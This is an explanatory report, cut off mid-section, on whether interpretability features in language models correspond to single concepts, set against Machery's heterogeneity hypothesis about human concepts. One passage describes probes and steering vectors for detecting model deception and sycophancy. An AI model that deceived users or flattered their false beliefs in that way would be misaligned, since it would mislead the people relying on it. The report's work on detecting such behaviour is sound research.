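# Do interpretability features in language models stand for single concepts or for heterogeneous bodies of knowledge?

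## What does it mean to say that a feature is a concept?

Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of language models, use "feature" to mean a direction or unit in a model's internal activity that they take to stand for something, such as dogs, French text, the Golden Gate Bridge or the truth of a sentence. They give each feature a short label, usually the name of a concept. Whether the label is accurate depends partly on how the network stores information and partly on what a concept is, which psychologists and philosophers have long debated. The philosopher Edouard Machery's heterogeneity hypothesis holds that people typically have several concepts for each category, such as dogs, and that these concepts are of kinds with little in common. So a feature labeled "dog" might stand for one unified concept, or it might be one part of a mixed body of knowledge that the model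 draws on differently in different contexts.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Almost all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers, called activations, for every token in the text. The activations vary with the text, while the weights, the numbers that determine how each layer computes, stay fixed after training.

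The list that passes from layer to layer at a given token is the residual stream. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's list on its own. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, add that MLPs often do the work of retrieving stored facts. Both parts add their output to the stream instead of replacing what is there. Write h₀ for the token's starting vector, and aₖ and mₖ for what the attention and the MLP of layer k contribute. After layer ℓ the stream holds

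h_ℓ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a_ℓ + m_ℓ)

The survey credits this additive picture to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The picture leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation, but works well enough as an approximation. At the token "dog", h₀ is much the same in any sentence. After a few layers, "the blind man's guide dog" and "the postman feared the dog" end in different vectors, because attention has added information from the words before "dog".

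### From neurons to directions

The simplest arrangement would be one number per concept. It makes sense to look for this in the hidden layer of an MLP, because a nonlinear function acts on each number there separately. These numbers are called neurons, and a common choice of function is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) describes the ideal case as an image classifier in which a neuron fires only for, say, a dog snout. In the residual stream, no operation singles out individual numbers, so there is little reason to expect any one of them to mean something by itself.

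Some neurons in image models come close to standing for a single concept, but this seems rare in language models. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things.

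Elhage, Hume and colleagues proposed superposition as the explanation, meaning that the network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. If most features are absent from most texts, a network can give each its own almost perpendicular direction, with only a little interference when two are present together. To show this, they trained a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it kept all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

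*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through an even smaller case, in which one number stores two features. We can call them "mentions a dog" and "mentions an invoice", each either 0 or 1, and store h = dog − invoice. Then ReLU(h) recovers the dog feature and ReLU(−h) recovers the invoice feature. The scheme fails only when a text mentions both, because h is then 0, just as it is when a text mentions neither. If each appears independently in one text out of a hundred, this happens in one text out of ten thousand. Without the ReLU, a readout explains at most half of the variance of either feature, however rare the two are.

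If networks do this on a large scale, single neurons are the wrong place to look and directions are the better unit. The linear representation hypothesis states the idea in general form. For a text x with properties ρ₁(x), ρ₂(x) and so on ("mentions a dog", "is in French"), there are fixed directions w₁, w₂, … such that

h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)w₁ + ρ₂(x)w₂ + …

The hypothesis has a strong version, in which every concept works like this, and a weak version, in which only some do. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak version and a fair number of counterexamples to the strong one, including features that spread over several interacting subspaces. They treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings.

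Superposition in large models is also less well established than its popularity suggests, and polysemantic neurons don't prove it. Shi and colleagues point out that if one neuron represents dogs and another represents invoices, rotating the two directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both, even though the directions are still perpendicular and don't overlap. The survey by Barez and colleagues also cites a demonstration that polysemantic neurons can arise in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own.

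### Probes, and how to score them

A linear probe starts from a concept the researcher has already chosen. To build one for dogs, the researcher collects sentences that mention dogs and sentences that don't, runs the model on all of them, and saves the residual-stream vector of each at some layer. The probe is a direction θ in the space of these vectors. Its score for a new vector x is θᵀx, the sum of the products of their corresponding entries.

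There are two common ways to choose the direction. Difference of means takes the average μ⁺ of the dog vectors and the average μ⁻ of the others, and sets θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻. Logistic regression models the probability that x comes from a dog sentence as σ(wᵀx + b), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. An optimiser adjusts w and b to bring these probabilities close to the sentences' labels, usually with a penalty on large weights, and the resulting w is the direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that difference of means depends only on the two class means, while logistic regression uses every training example to separate the classes.

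Logistic regression can separate two sets of sentences better than difference of means and still miss the direction one is looking for. Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain why in *The Geometry of Truth*, and a made-up example shows how this happens. Suppose that activations have two numbers, and that the model represents dogs along (1, 0) and outdoor scenes along (0.6, 0.8), so that the two directions overlap. Outdoor scenes are equally common in the sentences with and without dogs, and vary widely in strength. Difference of means returns the dog direction, (1, 0), because the outdoor part averages out. But an outdoor scene without a dog scores 0.6 on this direction, compared with 1 for a dog. Logistic regression moves towards (0.8, −0.6), on which outdoor scenes score 0. This direction detects dogs more cleanly but is no longer the dog direction, since adding it to an activation adds 1.25 units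 of dog and removes 0.75 units of outdoors.

Researchers usually report a detector's performance as the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. If two dog sentences score 0.9 and 0.4 and two others score 0.5 and 0.1, the dog sentence scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't require a threshold.

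The choice of method often affects AUROC less than the choice of test data does. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports average AUROCs in medical question answering of 0.721 for logistic regression and 0.724 for difference of means. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained deception probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They used pairs of conversations that differed only in whether the opening instruction described the assistant as honest or deceptive. On new pairs of the same form, three of their five probes reached 1.000. On role-play scenarios, where the honest and deceptive answers differ in wording, the best probe reached 0.706. They note that an earlier probe on a 70-billion-parameter model reached 0.964 on these scenarios,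 so model size may explain part of the drop. A high AUROC shows that a direction separates the positive examples from the negative ones, but not which differences between them it tracks.

### Steering

In steering, researchers test a direction v by changing the residual stream x while the model runs and seeing how the output changes. They either add a multiple of v, x → x + αv, or subtract the part of x that lies along v. In the best-known case, Anthropic's researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model worked the bridge into its answers.

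The made-up dog example suggests that the best direction for detecting a concept need not be the best for steering, and experiments partly support this. Marks and Tegmark found that difference-of-means directions classified true and false statements about as accurately as other probes and had more effect on the model's outputs. For deception and awareness of high stakes, Bajwa and Poesio found that logistic regression detected best on unfamiliar data, while difference of means steered most strongly. For sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), the pattern reversed, perhaps because of how the training replies were built.

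They measured steering by the model's yes-or-no verdict on whether a given transcript showed the behaviour, and by another language model's rating of the behaviour in freshly written text. The results often differed. On unfamiliar data, with few exceptions, steering changed the verdicts but barely changed the ratings. Similarly, a dog direction could make a model answer "yes" to "Is this text about dogs?" without making it more likely to write about dogs.

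### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works without labels. It is a second, much smaller network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units out of a large set. Given an activation vector x, it computes

z = ReLU(W_e(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_d z + b

Each entry of z is a latent, and there are usually several times as many latents as there are numbers in x. Row i of the matrix W_e is a template, and latent i becomes active when x − b matches the template strongly enough to get past the offset in c; otherwise ReLU sets it to zero. Column i of W_d is the direction that latent i contributes to the reconstruction x̂. Written out, x̂ is b plus a weighted sum of fixed directions, which is the linear representation hypothesis turned into a recipe. Training minimises the average over a large body of text of

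‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The squared error penalises poor reconstruction. The other term is the sum of the latent values multiplied by a constant λ, so every active latent adds to the loss and most end up at zero. Halving every latent and doubling every column of W_d would halve this penalty without changing the reconstruction, so researchers usually hold the columns at length one. The penalty still makes latent values too small, and one popular variant drops it and keeps only the K largest latents for each activation.

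*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) set out the procedure that most later work follows, which is to sample activations, train the autoencoder on them, and interpret the latents. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues used the same procedure on a one-layer transformer in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). According to Anthropic's summary of that paper, 512 neurons yielded more than 4,000 features. Later work on large models has produced millions of features.

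The loss used to train an SAE doesn't refer to concepts, so researchers label the latents afterwards. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Position*, a paper on what SAEs are good for. Researchers show a language model some texts on which a latent is highly active and some on which it isn't, ask what the former have in common, and then check how well the resulting description predicts the latent's activity on other texts. The label "dog" is therefore a summary of the texts that activate a latent most, with a score for how well it predicts the latent's activity. There is some reason to distrust that score, because Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values did nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A plain probe also tends to beat an SAE on a question fixed in advance,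 such as whether a text mentions dogs. Peng and colleagues conclude that SAEs are most useful when nobody knows beforehand which concept to look for.

### "Feature" and "concept" in two fields

*What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay by a philosopher of cognitive science, shows that interpretability papers use the word "feature" both for something inside the network and for something in the world that the network detects. Philosophers call the first the vehicle and the second the content. If a direction in the residual stream represents dogs, the direction is the vehicle and dogs are the content.

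Definitions of "feature" also differ. Elhage and colleagues preferred, without much confidence, to define features as properties of the input that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, define them as units that do not decompose into simpler independent factors. Under that definition, a dog direction that turned out to bundle separable parts would not count as a feature. This report uses the term more loosely, for a direction or unit that researchers take to stand for something, which leaves open whether a feature can have separable parts.

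Interpretability researchers and psychologists can mean different things by "concept". Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts, such as "a dog". They require a feature to both predict the concept's presence and affect the model's behaviour. A psychologist who talks about somebody's concept of dog usually means a body of knowledge, the stored information about dogs that a person uses to recognise one, guess what it will do, and understand a sentence about it. A direction that becomes active whenever dogs come up, and makes the model talk about dogs when someone amplifies it, would satisfy the interpretability definition even if it contained no facts about dogs.

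### Four ways for "one feature, one concept" to fail

Take the claim that a certain latent is the model's concept of dog. It can go wrong in four ways.

1. One unit has several contents. The latent is active for dogs and also for invoices, so "dog" is at best half of the right label.
2. One content has several units. There is a latent for dogs in veterinary advice, another for dogs in children's stories and a third for beagles, and none of them is the dog latent. Larger SAEs often replace one latent with several narrower ones (feature splitting), and a general latent may stay silent where a more specific one has taken over its role (feature absorption).
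3. The representation of the thing changes with context. The vector at "dog" after "the blind man's guide" is not the vector at "dog" after "the postman feared the", and the model may go on to produce different facts about dogs in the two cases. (The "dog" in "hot dog" is something else, a word with another meaning.)
4. The model holds different kinds of knowledge about the thing. It may have a prototype of dogs, which is information about their typical properties: four legs, fur, barking. It may have exemplars, which is information about particular dogs, such as Laika, whom the Soviet Union sent into orbit. And it may have a theory of dogs, which is causal, functional and generic knowledge: dogs descend from wolves, and they pant to cool down.

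Only the last of these is the heterogeneity hypothesis. Machery's claim is about human minds, so the question here is whether a counterpart holds for language models. For it to hold, the different kinds of knowledge would have to have little in common and serve separate functions. A long list of assorted facts would not be enough.

Each of the other failures can occur without heterogeneity. In the one-number code above, a single unit carries both dogs and invoices, yet everything the model has stored about dogs could be one prototype. Twenty dog latents could divide that prototype among them, with one for the fur, one for the barking and one for each common breed, and the knowledge would still be of one kind. A prototype can also have weights that change with context, so that the fur counts for more after "the child hugged the dog" and the barking counts for more after "the burglar heard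 the dog". The vectors and the model's continuations then differ even though they draw on the same prototype.

A latent can also look like a single concept when the knowledge behind it is heterogeneous. Imagine a latent that is active only for dogs, is the only latent for dogs, and behaves the same in every context. Later MLPs might use its direction to retrieve typical properties from one set of weights, facts about famous dogs from another and causal knowledge from a third. Checks on the latent itself would not reveal this division, and neither would counting latents or measuring how far a vector moves between two sentences. Revealing it takes an experiment in which one kind of knowledge about dogs, such as which properties are typical, breaks down while another, such as why dogs pant, stays intact.

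## What is the heterogeneity hypothesis about human concepts?

From the 1970s on, psychologists argued mainly about what kind of knowledge a concept consists of. Some thought a person's concept of dog stores what dogs are typically like. Others thought it stores memories of particular dogs, and still others thought it stores something like a small scientific theory of dogs. Each account explained some experimental results more easily than its rivals did. In *Doing Without Concepts* (2009), Machery argued that the three groups had been describing different things. In his view, people typically have a prototype, a set of exemplars and a theory of dogs, and each of these is a separate concept of dog.

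### Machery's definition of a concept

Machery starts from a definition that he thinks psychologists already use without stating it. On this definition, a concept of dogs is a body of knowledge about dogs that a person stores in long-term memory and uses by default in most or all higher cognitive processes that lead to judgments about dogs. These processes include categorization (deciding whether something is a dog), induction (concluding that what is true of some dogs is true of others), and understanding sentences about dogs. In *Précis of Doing without Concepts*, his 2010 summary of the book, Machery contrasts such knowledge with a speaker's implicit knowledge of English syntax, which the speaker uses only to parse and produce sentences.

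Knowledge that a process uses by default comes to mind automatically in almost any context. The rest of what a person knows about dogs is background knowledge, which she can use when the default knowledge isn't enough. Machery illustrates the difference with the sentence "A cheetah can outrun a man". Most people agree with it because they don't think of the cheetahs it is false of, such as a day-old cheetah or one carrying a hundred-pound weight. He predicts that people in a hurry would reject "A man can outrun a cheetah", but that people with more time could think of a lame cheetah and accept it.

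The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou tested something close to this in 1982 by timing how quickly people confirmed that a thing has a certain property. They took about as long to confirm that skunks stink after reading "The skunk was under a large willow" as after reading a sentence about the smell. But they took longer to confirm that a roof can be walked on when the preceding sentence gave them no reason to think about that. So the smell seems to come to mind whenever people read about a skunk, but they seem to think of walking on a roof only when the context prompts it.

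Barsalou later doubted that people retrieve the same concept each time and suggested that they put together a new one for each occasion. He pointed out that judgments of how typical something is vary a good deal, with two people's ratings correlating at only about 0.5. But one person's ratings on two occasions correlate at about 0.8, and Machery takes this as evidence that each person has a stable default. He allows for some variation by supposing that people first retrieve the default knowledge and then adapt it to the situation. The 0.8 correlation fits his view but doesn't rule out Barsalou's, since a person who builds a new concept each time from the same memories, in the same laboratory, would also give similar ratings twice.

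Machery also needs a way to count concepts, since someone can know many things about dogs and still have only one concept of them. He gives two conditions, either of which is enough to put two pieces of knowledge in different concepts:

- *Connection.* Retrieving and using one piece doesn't make it easier to retrieve and use the other. If thinking of water as transparent doesn't help a person to recall that it consists of H₂O, she has two concepts of water.
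- *Coordination.* The two pieces lead to conflicting judgments, and the person treats neither judgment as overruling the other. Someone may believe both that grandmothers have gray hair and that grandmothers are mothers of parents. If she meets a young grandmother and lets the second belief settle the matter, the two beliefs can belong to one concept, with the gray hair as a rule of thumb. If she holds both verdicts to be equally good, she has two concepts.

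These conditions make the heterogeneity hypothesis much stronger than the claim that people know several kinds of facts about dogs. Machery calls that weaker claim fairly uncontroversial.

### The five claims

*Review of Machery, ‘Doing Without Concepts’* lists the claims that make up the hypothesis:

1. A person typically has several concepts for each category, substance or kind of event.
2. Concepts of the same thing have very few properties in common, because they belong to very different kinds.
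3. Prototypes, exemplars and theories are among these kinds.
4. People typically use prototypes, exemplars and theories in distinct cognitive processes.
5. Psychologists should drop "concept" from their theoretical vocabulary.

Machery claims that researchers will discover few properties that prototypes, exemplars and theories share, beyond those that follow from his definition of a concept. By that definition, all three are bodies of knowledge in long-term memory. But they contain different types of information and are used in different kinds of computation, and people probably acquire them in different ways.

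### Prototypes

A prototype is a statistical summary that can record both which properties are typical of dogs and which distinguish dogs from other things. Having four legs is typical of dogs but doesn't distinguish them from cats, while barking is typical and does distinguish them. To decide whether an animal is a dog, a person compares it with the prototype and adds up the matches, perhaps with one point for four legs, one for fur and three for barking. A dog that never barks loses three points but may still score high enough to be classified as a dog.

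Eleanor Rosch's experiments in the 1970s did much to end the dominance of the older view that a concept is a definition, a list of conditions that all members of a category meet and nothing else does. People recognize typical birds, such as robins, faster and more accurately than atypical ones, such as penguins. If people categorized birds by a definition, they should be equally quick to recognize both, because a penguin would meet the definition just as fully as a robin.

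Rosch and Carolyn Mervis looked for the source of typicality in a 1975 study. They gave students the names of things, such as "chair" and "telephone", and a short time to list each thing's attributes. They then scored each member of a category by how many of its attributes other members shared. A chair shares many attributes with other furniture, while a telephone shares very few. In all six categories, which included furniture, fruit and vehicles, these scores correlated strongly with other people's ratings of typicality (0.84 to 0.94). One would expect this if people summarize a category by its common properties, although it doesn't show that they store the summary.

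### Exemplars

According to exemplar theorists, a person recognizes a new dog by its similarity to particular dogs she remembers.

Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer designed a test in 1978 that separates this account from prototypes. Their participants learned to sort items that varied in four respects, such as shape, color and size, with two possible values for each. With the values written as 1 and 0, the items were:

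| Category | Items |
|---|---|
| A | 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101, 0111 |
| B | 1100, 0110, 0001, 0000 |

Most members of A have a 1 in any given position, so the prototype of A is 1111. The item 1110 matches the prototype in three positions and 1010 matches it in only two, so 1110 should be easier to learn if people use prototypes. If people instead compare items with remembered exemplars, 1010 should be easier, because it differs in just one position from two other members of A (1110 and 1011) and from no member of B. The item 1110 differs in one position from only one other member of A, and from two members of B (1100 and 0110). Participants made fewer errors on 1010.

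Medin and Schaffer's model makes this prediction by multiplying an item's similarity to an exemplar, which starts at 1, by a fraction for every mismatch. If the fraction is 0.2, one mismatch gives a similarity of 0.2, two give 0.04 and three give 0.008. The probability of answering "A" is the item's total similarity to the members of A divided by its total similarity to all nine items. This comes to 76% for 1110 and 92% for 1010.

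Robert Nosofsky extended the model in 1986 to items that vary along continuous dimensions, such as length. He took similarity to be exp(−c·d), where d is the distance between two items and c sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. He also weighted each dimension by how much attention people pay to it. His participants saw semicircles that differed in size and in the angle of a line drawn inside them. In one task they told the individual figures apart, and in others they sorted them into two categories. Nosofsky could predict the sorting from the confusions in the first task, provided he let the attention weights change from task to task.

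Medin and Schaffer's categories may have encouraged people to rely on exemplars, though. In a commentary published with the précis, Couchman and colleagues note that the members of such categories share few features, which makes it hard to form a prototype. Participants also see the same nine items again and again, so they naturally memorize them. In *Prototypes in the Mist*, Smith and Minda (1998) compared small, poorly separated categories of this sort with larger, better separated ones, and fitted both kinds of model at successive stages of learning. For the small categories, the exemplar model did better from early on. For the large ones, the prototype model did much better at first and lost its advantage only slowly. Testing only one kind of category could therefore have made either theory look right.

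### A case where prototypes and exemplars disagree

The two kinds of knowledge can lead to opposite answers. Suppose someone has seen two fish of species A, 1 and 9 centimeters long, and two of species B, 6 and 8 centimeters long. She now has to judge the species of a 5.5-centimeter fish from its length alone.

If she has stored prototypes, she compares the new fish with the average of each species. The average is 5 for A and 7 for B, so the fish is 0.5 from A and 1.5 from B, and she answers "A". If she has stored exemplars, she compares it with each fish she remembers. With similarity as exp(−distance), the totals are:

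A: exp(−4.5) + exp(−3.5) ≈ 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.04

B: exp(−0.5) + exp(−2.5) ≈ 0.61 + 0.08 = 0.69

She now answers "B", with a probability of 0.69/(0.04 + 0.69), or about 94%. The prototype and the exemplars lead to different answers because the average length for species A is 5 centimeters, but one of its two fish was much shorter and the other much longer. Only the exemplars retain the fact that neither fish was close to 5 centimeters long.

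Causal knowledge could settle the question in another way. Suppose she also knows that A hatches at 1 centimeter and grows to 9, and that B gives birth to live young that are never shorter than 6. An A passes through 5.5 centimeters as it grows, but a B is never that short, so the fish must be an A. She reaches the same answer as with the prototypes, but she would keep it even if the average length for A were 3 centimeters.

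In most cases, however, prototypes and exemplars lead to the same answer, so it is hard to tell which people use. If a category has remembered members at 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, an item at 5 has a total similarity to them of about 2.0, and an item at 7 has about 1.6. An exemplar model therefore rates the middle item higher without computing an average. It also predicts that people will find central members more typical and recognize them faster, the findings that made prototypes popular.

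### Theories

When people use a theory to categorize something, they reason about what would explain it and may disregard what it looks like.

The best-known evidence comes from a 1989 study by Lance Rips. He asked people to imagine a round object of a size between the largest quarter and the smallest pizza they could think of, say three inches across. Some were asked which of the two the object was more similar to, and they tended to choose the quarter. Others were asked which it was more likely to be, and they tended to choose the pizza. Quarters are all the same size, but a cook can make a very small pizza. If people categorized purely by similarity, both questions should have received the same answer.

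It isn't clear that people need causal knowledge to judge that Rips's three-inch object is a pizza. They could use statistics alone if they stored how much sizes vary as well as the average. Suppose pizzas average 12 inches with a standard deviation of 3, and quarters average 1 inch with a standard deviation of 0.01. The object is then 3 standard deviations from the average pizza and 200 from the average quarter, so a person would classify it as a pizza. Rips's result counts against prototypes that contain only an average, but it is compatible with prototypes that also include the variation.

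Studies of transformed animals are harder to explain with statistics of this kind. Frank Keil found in 1989 that children reliably say that an animal born a skunk is still a skunk after it is changed to look and behave like a cat, even though it now has the properties typical of cats. The children seem to assume that something inside the animal makes it a skunk and that the change did not affect that inner part.

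Machery uses both studies as evidence that theories are concepts, and his definition requires a concept to be default knowledge. Blanchard, in another commentary on the précis, objects that neither Rips nor Keil asked for quick answers. With time to think about an odd question, people may have drawn on background knowledge. Blanchard cites a 1994 study by Edward Smith and Steven Sloman, who told participants to categorize quickly and couldn't reproduce Rips's result. The objection is a serious difficulty for Machery because he relies on time pressure himself in the cheetah example.

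In 2006, Christian Luhmann and colleagues found better evidence for the heterogeneity hypothesis. Their participants learned how the features of fictional animals caused one another, and used this knowledge even when they had to categorize the animals as fast as possible. So causal knowledge can be part of what people retrieve by default. But Blanchard points out that the participants may have just given more weight to features that cause others, and then added up the weighted matches as they would with a prototype. That would support the claim that people have theories, but not that they use them in a separate categorization process.

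The case that people use theories is stronger for induction. In 2000, Julia Proffitt and colleagues asked landscapers, taxonomists and park maintenance workers how likely other trees were to share a property found in some trees. The experts' answers and the reasons they gave often depended on a possible mechanism, such as how a disease might spread from one tree to another. If they had relied on prototypes, they should instead have generalized more readily from typical trees. However, what tree experts know about trees may not be typical of what most people know about most things.

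### Do people use them in separate processes?

Machery accepts three kinds of evidence for separate processes. The first is that one task suits prototypes and another suits exemplars. The second is that people are slower and less consistent when two processes running at the same time give conflicting answers than when the answers agree. The third is a dissociation, in which some condition changes or damages one process but not the other.

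In a 1991 study, Scott Allen and Lee Brooks taught participants a rule for sorting drawings of imaginary animals into "builders" and "diggers". An animal was a builder if it had at least two of three features, such as long legs, an angular body and spots. Participants practiced the rule on a few animals and then sorted new ones. Each new animal closely resembled one from the practice set, but some belonged to the other category. For example, a new digger might look like an old builder except that it lacked spots, leaving it with only one of the three features. Participants made more errors on these animals than on new ones whose lookalike belonged to the same category, and they were slower even when they answered correctly. The remembered animals influenced them even though they knew a rule that always gave the correct answer.

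This is good evidence that people use exemplars by default, since nobody had asked the participants to compare the animals with old ones and they would have done better not to. But *Exemplar effects in the context of a categorization rule* reports that the effect disappeared when each item didn't form a distinctive whole, because a loose set of features doesn't remind people of a particular earlier animal.

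Smith, Patalano and Jonides (1998), in *Alternative strategies of categorization*, argue that applying a rule and judging similarity to remembered exemplars are different kinds of process, and that psychologists were wrong to assume there was only one. They looked for a dissociation between the two using similar animals. One group of participants learned to categorize the animals by a rule, and another memorized which category each animal belonged to. Both groups then categorized animals while a scanner measured blood flow in their brains. The two strategies engaged partly different regions, and applying the rule drew more on areas in the frontal lobes.

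The scans show that people can categorize in two ways when an experimenter sets them up to do so, but not that they do both by default. The results also don't closely match Machery's three kinds of concept. The rule "at least two of long legs, an angular body and spots" isn't a theory, since it leaves out what causes what, and it isn't a summary of what builders are typically like. Both experiments support the general idea that categorization involves several processes, but they provide much less evidence about whether prototypes and theories each have their own process.

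A more direct test of prototypes against exemplars uses people with amnesia. Barbara Knowlton and Larry Squire (1993) showed patients a series of dot patterns that were all distortions of one underlying pattern. The patients could later tell new distortions from unrelated patterns about as well as healthy people, but they were much worse at recognizing the patterns they had already seen. They appeared to have kept a prototype but lost the exemplars.

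Nosofsky and Safa Zaki showed in 1998 that exemplars alone can produce the same result if the patients' memories are blurred but not gone. Someone with a vague memory of five dogs can still tell a dog from a lamp, but may not know whether she has met a particular dog before. Recognizing an old item takes sharper memories than categorizing a new one, so damage to a single store could harm the first ability far more than the second. In *Exemplar-based accounts of “multiple-system” phenomena in perceptual categorization*, Nosofsky and Johansen also show that a single exemplar model can account for many findings that other researchers had explained with separate rules or prototypes, including several dissociations.

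This means that the evidence for separating prototypes from exemplars is weaker than the number of experiments suggests. It doesn't prove that there is only one process, because a flexible model can fit results that several processes produced. Virtel makes a similar complaint in *A Response to Machery's Response*. He and Gualtiero Piccinini argue that Machery hasn't shown that people use prototypes and exemplars in distinct processes. According to Virtel, Machery replied by weakening his argument instead of defending the claim.

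Even if the processes are separate, the different bodies of knowledge could still be parts of one concept. To argue that they are separate concepts, Machery uses his coordination condition. He and Selja Seppälä gave people pairs of sentences such as "In a sense, tomatoes are a fruit" and "In a sense, tomatoes are not a fruit". Depending on the pair, between 20% and 80% of participants accepted both. Machery suggests that people consult their theory of tomatoes for one sentence and their prototype for the other, and don't treat either answer as overriding the other. The words "in a sense" probably inflate these percentages, because they prompt people to look for a sense in which each sentence is true. Someone with a single concept of tomatoes could also accept both sentences, because "fruit" means one thing to botanists and another to cooks. Machery calls this evidence tentative.

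Little is known about when people use each kind of knowledge. According to Machery's summary of the research, thinking aloud encourages people to use theories, while unfamiliar categories and categories whose members have little in common encourage them to use exemplars. He adds that experts rely on theories when making inductions. He acknowledges that nobody has systematically studied how the mind chooses between conflicting answers.

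### Why Machery wants to drop the word "concept"

Machery's most controversial claim is that psychologists would be better off without the term "concept". He still accepts that people have concepts, in the sense of bodies of knowledge that fit his definition. His claim doesn't extend to everyday speech, and he thinks philosophers are asking a different question. When philosophers talk about a person's concept of dog, they usually mean whatever enables her to have beliefs and desires about dogs at all.

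His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. In psychology, "concept" refers to the bodies of knowledge that higher cognition uses by default.
2. These are prototypes, exemplars and theories, which have few scientifically interesting properties in common.
3. **A scientific kind must support many inductions.** Its members must share many important properties because of some causal mechanism, so that what scientists learn from some members holds for the others.
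4. "Concept" therefore doesn't pick out a scientific kind, which creates a presumption against using it in psychology.
5. The benefits of keeping the term don't clearly outweigh the costs, so psychologists should give it up.

Water is such a kind. All samples consist of the same molecules, so a chemist who measures the boiling point of one pure sample can expect the next to boil at the same temperature under the same pressure. Jade is not such a kind, because jewelers use the name for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. A chemist who works out the composition of one piece can't assume that the next has the same composition, and will do better to use the minerals' separate names. Machery thinks that "concept", like "jade", covers different kinds of things. If a psychologist finds that people compare things with their prototypes by adding up matching features, she has no reason to expect that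 they use their theories in the same way.

Some generalizations do hold for prototypes, exemplars and theories alike. People probably retrieve all of them faster the more often they use them, but that is likely to be true of memories in general, so it gives psychologists no reason to keep "concept" as a separate term. Machery himself reports a finding that is a bigger problem for his view. When people combine concepts, such as when they imagine a "pet fish", they seem to use prototypes, exemplars and theories together in a single process. This is a discovery about concepts as such, and more discoveries like it would weaken the second step.

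The requirement that a scientific kind support many inductions is also open to question. It sets no minimum number, and scientists keep some terms that group things by what they do. Biologists still talk about wings, although wings evolved separately in birds and insects and are made of different materials. Machery partly accepts this point. He admits that picking out natural kinds may not be the main purpose of terms in every science, which is why he speaks of a presumption and adds the comparison of benefits and drawbacks.

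Machery argues that the word "concept" leads psychologists to look for features that all concepts share, and to treat evidence for exemplars as evidence against prototypes. He sees convenience as the word's only benefit, and suggests that anyone who needs a general term can say "bodies of knowledge used in higher cognition". He thinks that if psychologists talked about prototypes, exemplars and theories instead, they would have to address the neglected question of how the processes that use them work together. Many of his critics accept much of the evidence but keep the word. Some treat the three as parts of one concept, some as several kinds of concept that still belong together, and others as information that a person retrieves using a single mental label.

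## What do critics of the heterogeneity hypothesis say instead?

### One concept with several parts

Decades before Machery's book, psychologists already had hybrid accounts of concepts, which accept prototypes, exemplars and theories together. On a hybrid account, a person's prototype, exemplars and theory of dogs are linked parts of one concept of dog. A hybrid theorist can agree with Machery that the parts contain different kinds of information, and even that different processes use them. Keil (2010) defended such accounts in *Hybrid vigor and conceptual structure*, a commentary on Machery's précis.

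Machery replies that the parts of one concept would have to be both connected and coordinated, and that prototypes, exemplars and theories fail at least one of these conditions. In ordinary cases, though, they seem to be connected. In *The big concepts paper*, Vicente and Martínez Manrique describe someone who sees an animal near the shore and uses a prototype to classify it as a bird because it looks like one. She then moves easily to a theory, using what she knows about seabirds to conclude that it probably eats fish.

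Machery's case rests mostly on coordination. In *Against hybrid theories of concepts*, he and Seppälä argue from judgments like those about tomatoes, where many people accept two apparently contradictory sentences. They claim only tentative support for the heterogeneity hypothesis. Machery also cites a 1994 study by Barbara Malt, in which participants judged that many liquids they don't call water contain more H₂O than many liquids they do. He concludes that people have a theory that water is H₂O and a separate prototype that covers where water comes from, what it looks like and what people do with it.

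Several commentators thought Machery's requirements for hybrids were too strict. Scarantino's *Evidence of Coordination as a Cure for Concept Eliminativism* calls Machery's notion of coordination unduly restrictive. Gonnerman and Weinberg's *Two uneliminated uses for “concepts”* (2010) argues that the principle behind it is too strong even by his own standards.

Vicente and Martínez Manrique use the word "book" to explain what is wrong with it. Suppose someone is holding a coffee-stained old paperback of *Madame Bovary*, and a friend says it's a nice book. This is true in one sense, of the novel, and false in another, of the object. But linguists usually say that "book" expresses one concept with two aspects, the text and the physical volume. They call such words polysemous. If "tomato" works the same way, people could accept both sentences about tomatoes and still have a single concept.

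According to Vicente and Martínez Manrique, Machery has since admitted that coordination may fail as a criterion. He still wants hybrid theorists to say what makes two bodies of knowledge parts of one concept, since otherwise their view is just his own in different words. Their answer is "functional stable coactivation", which has three conditions:

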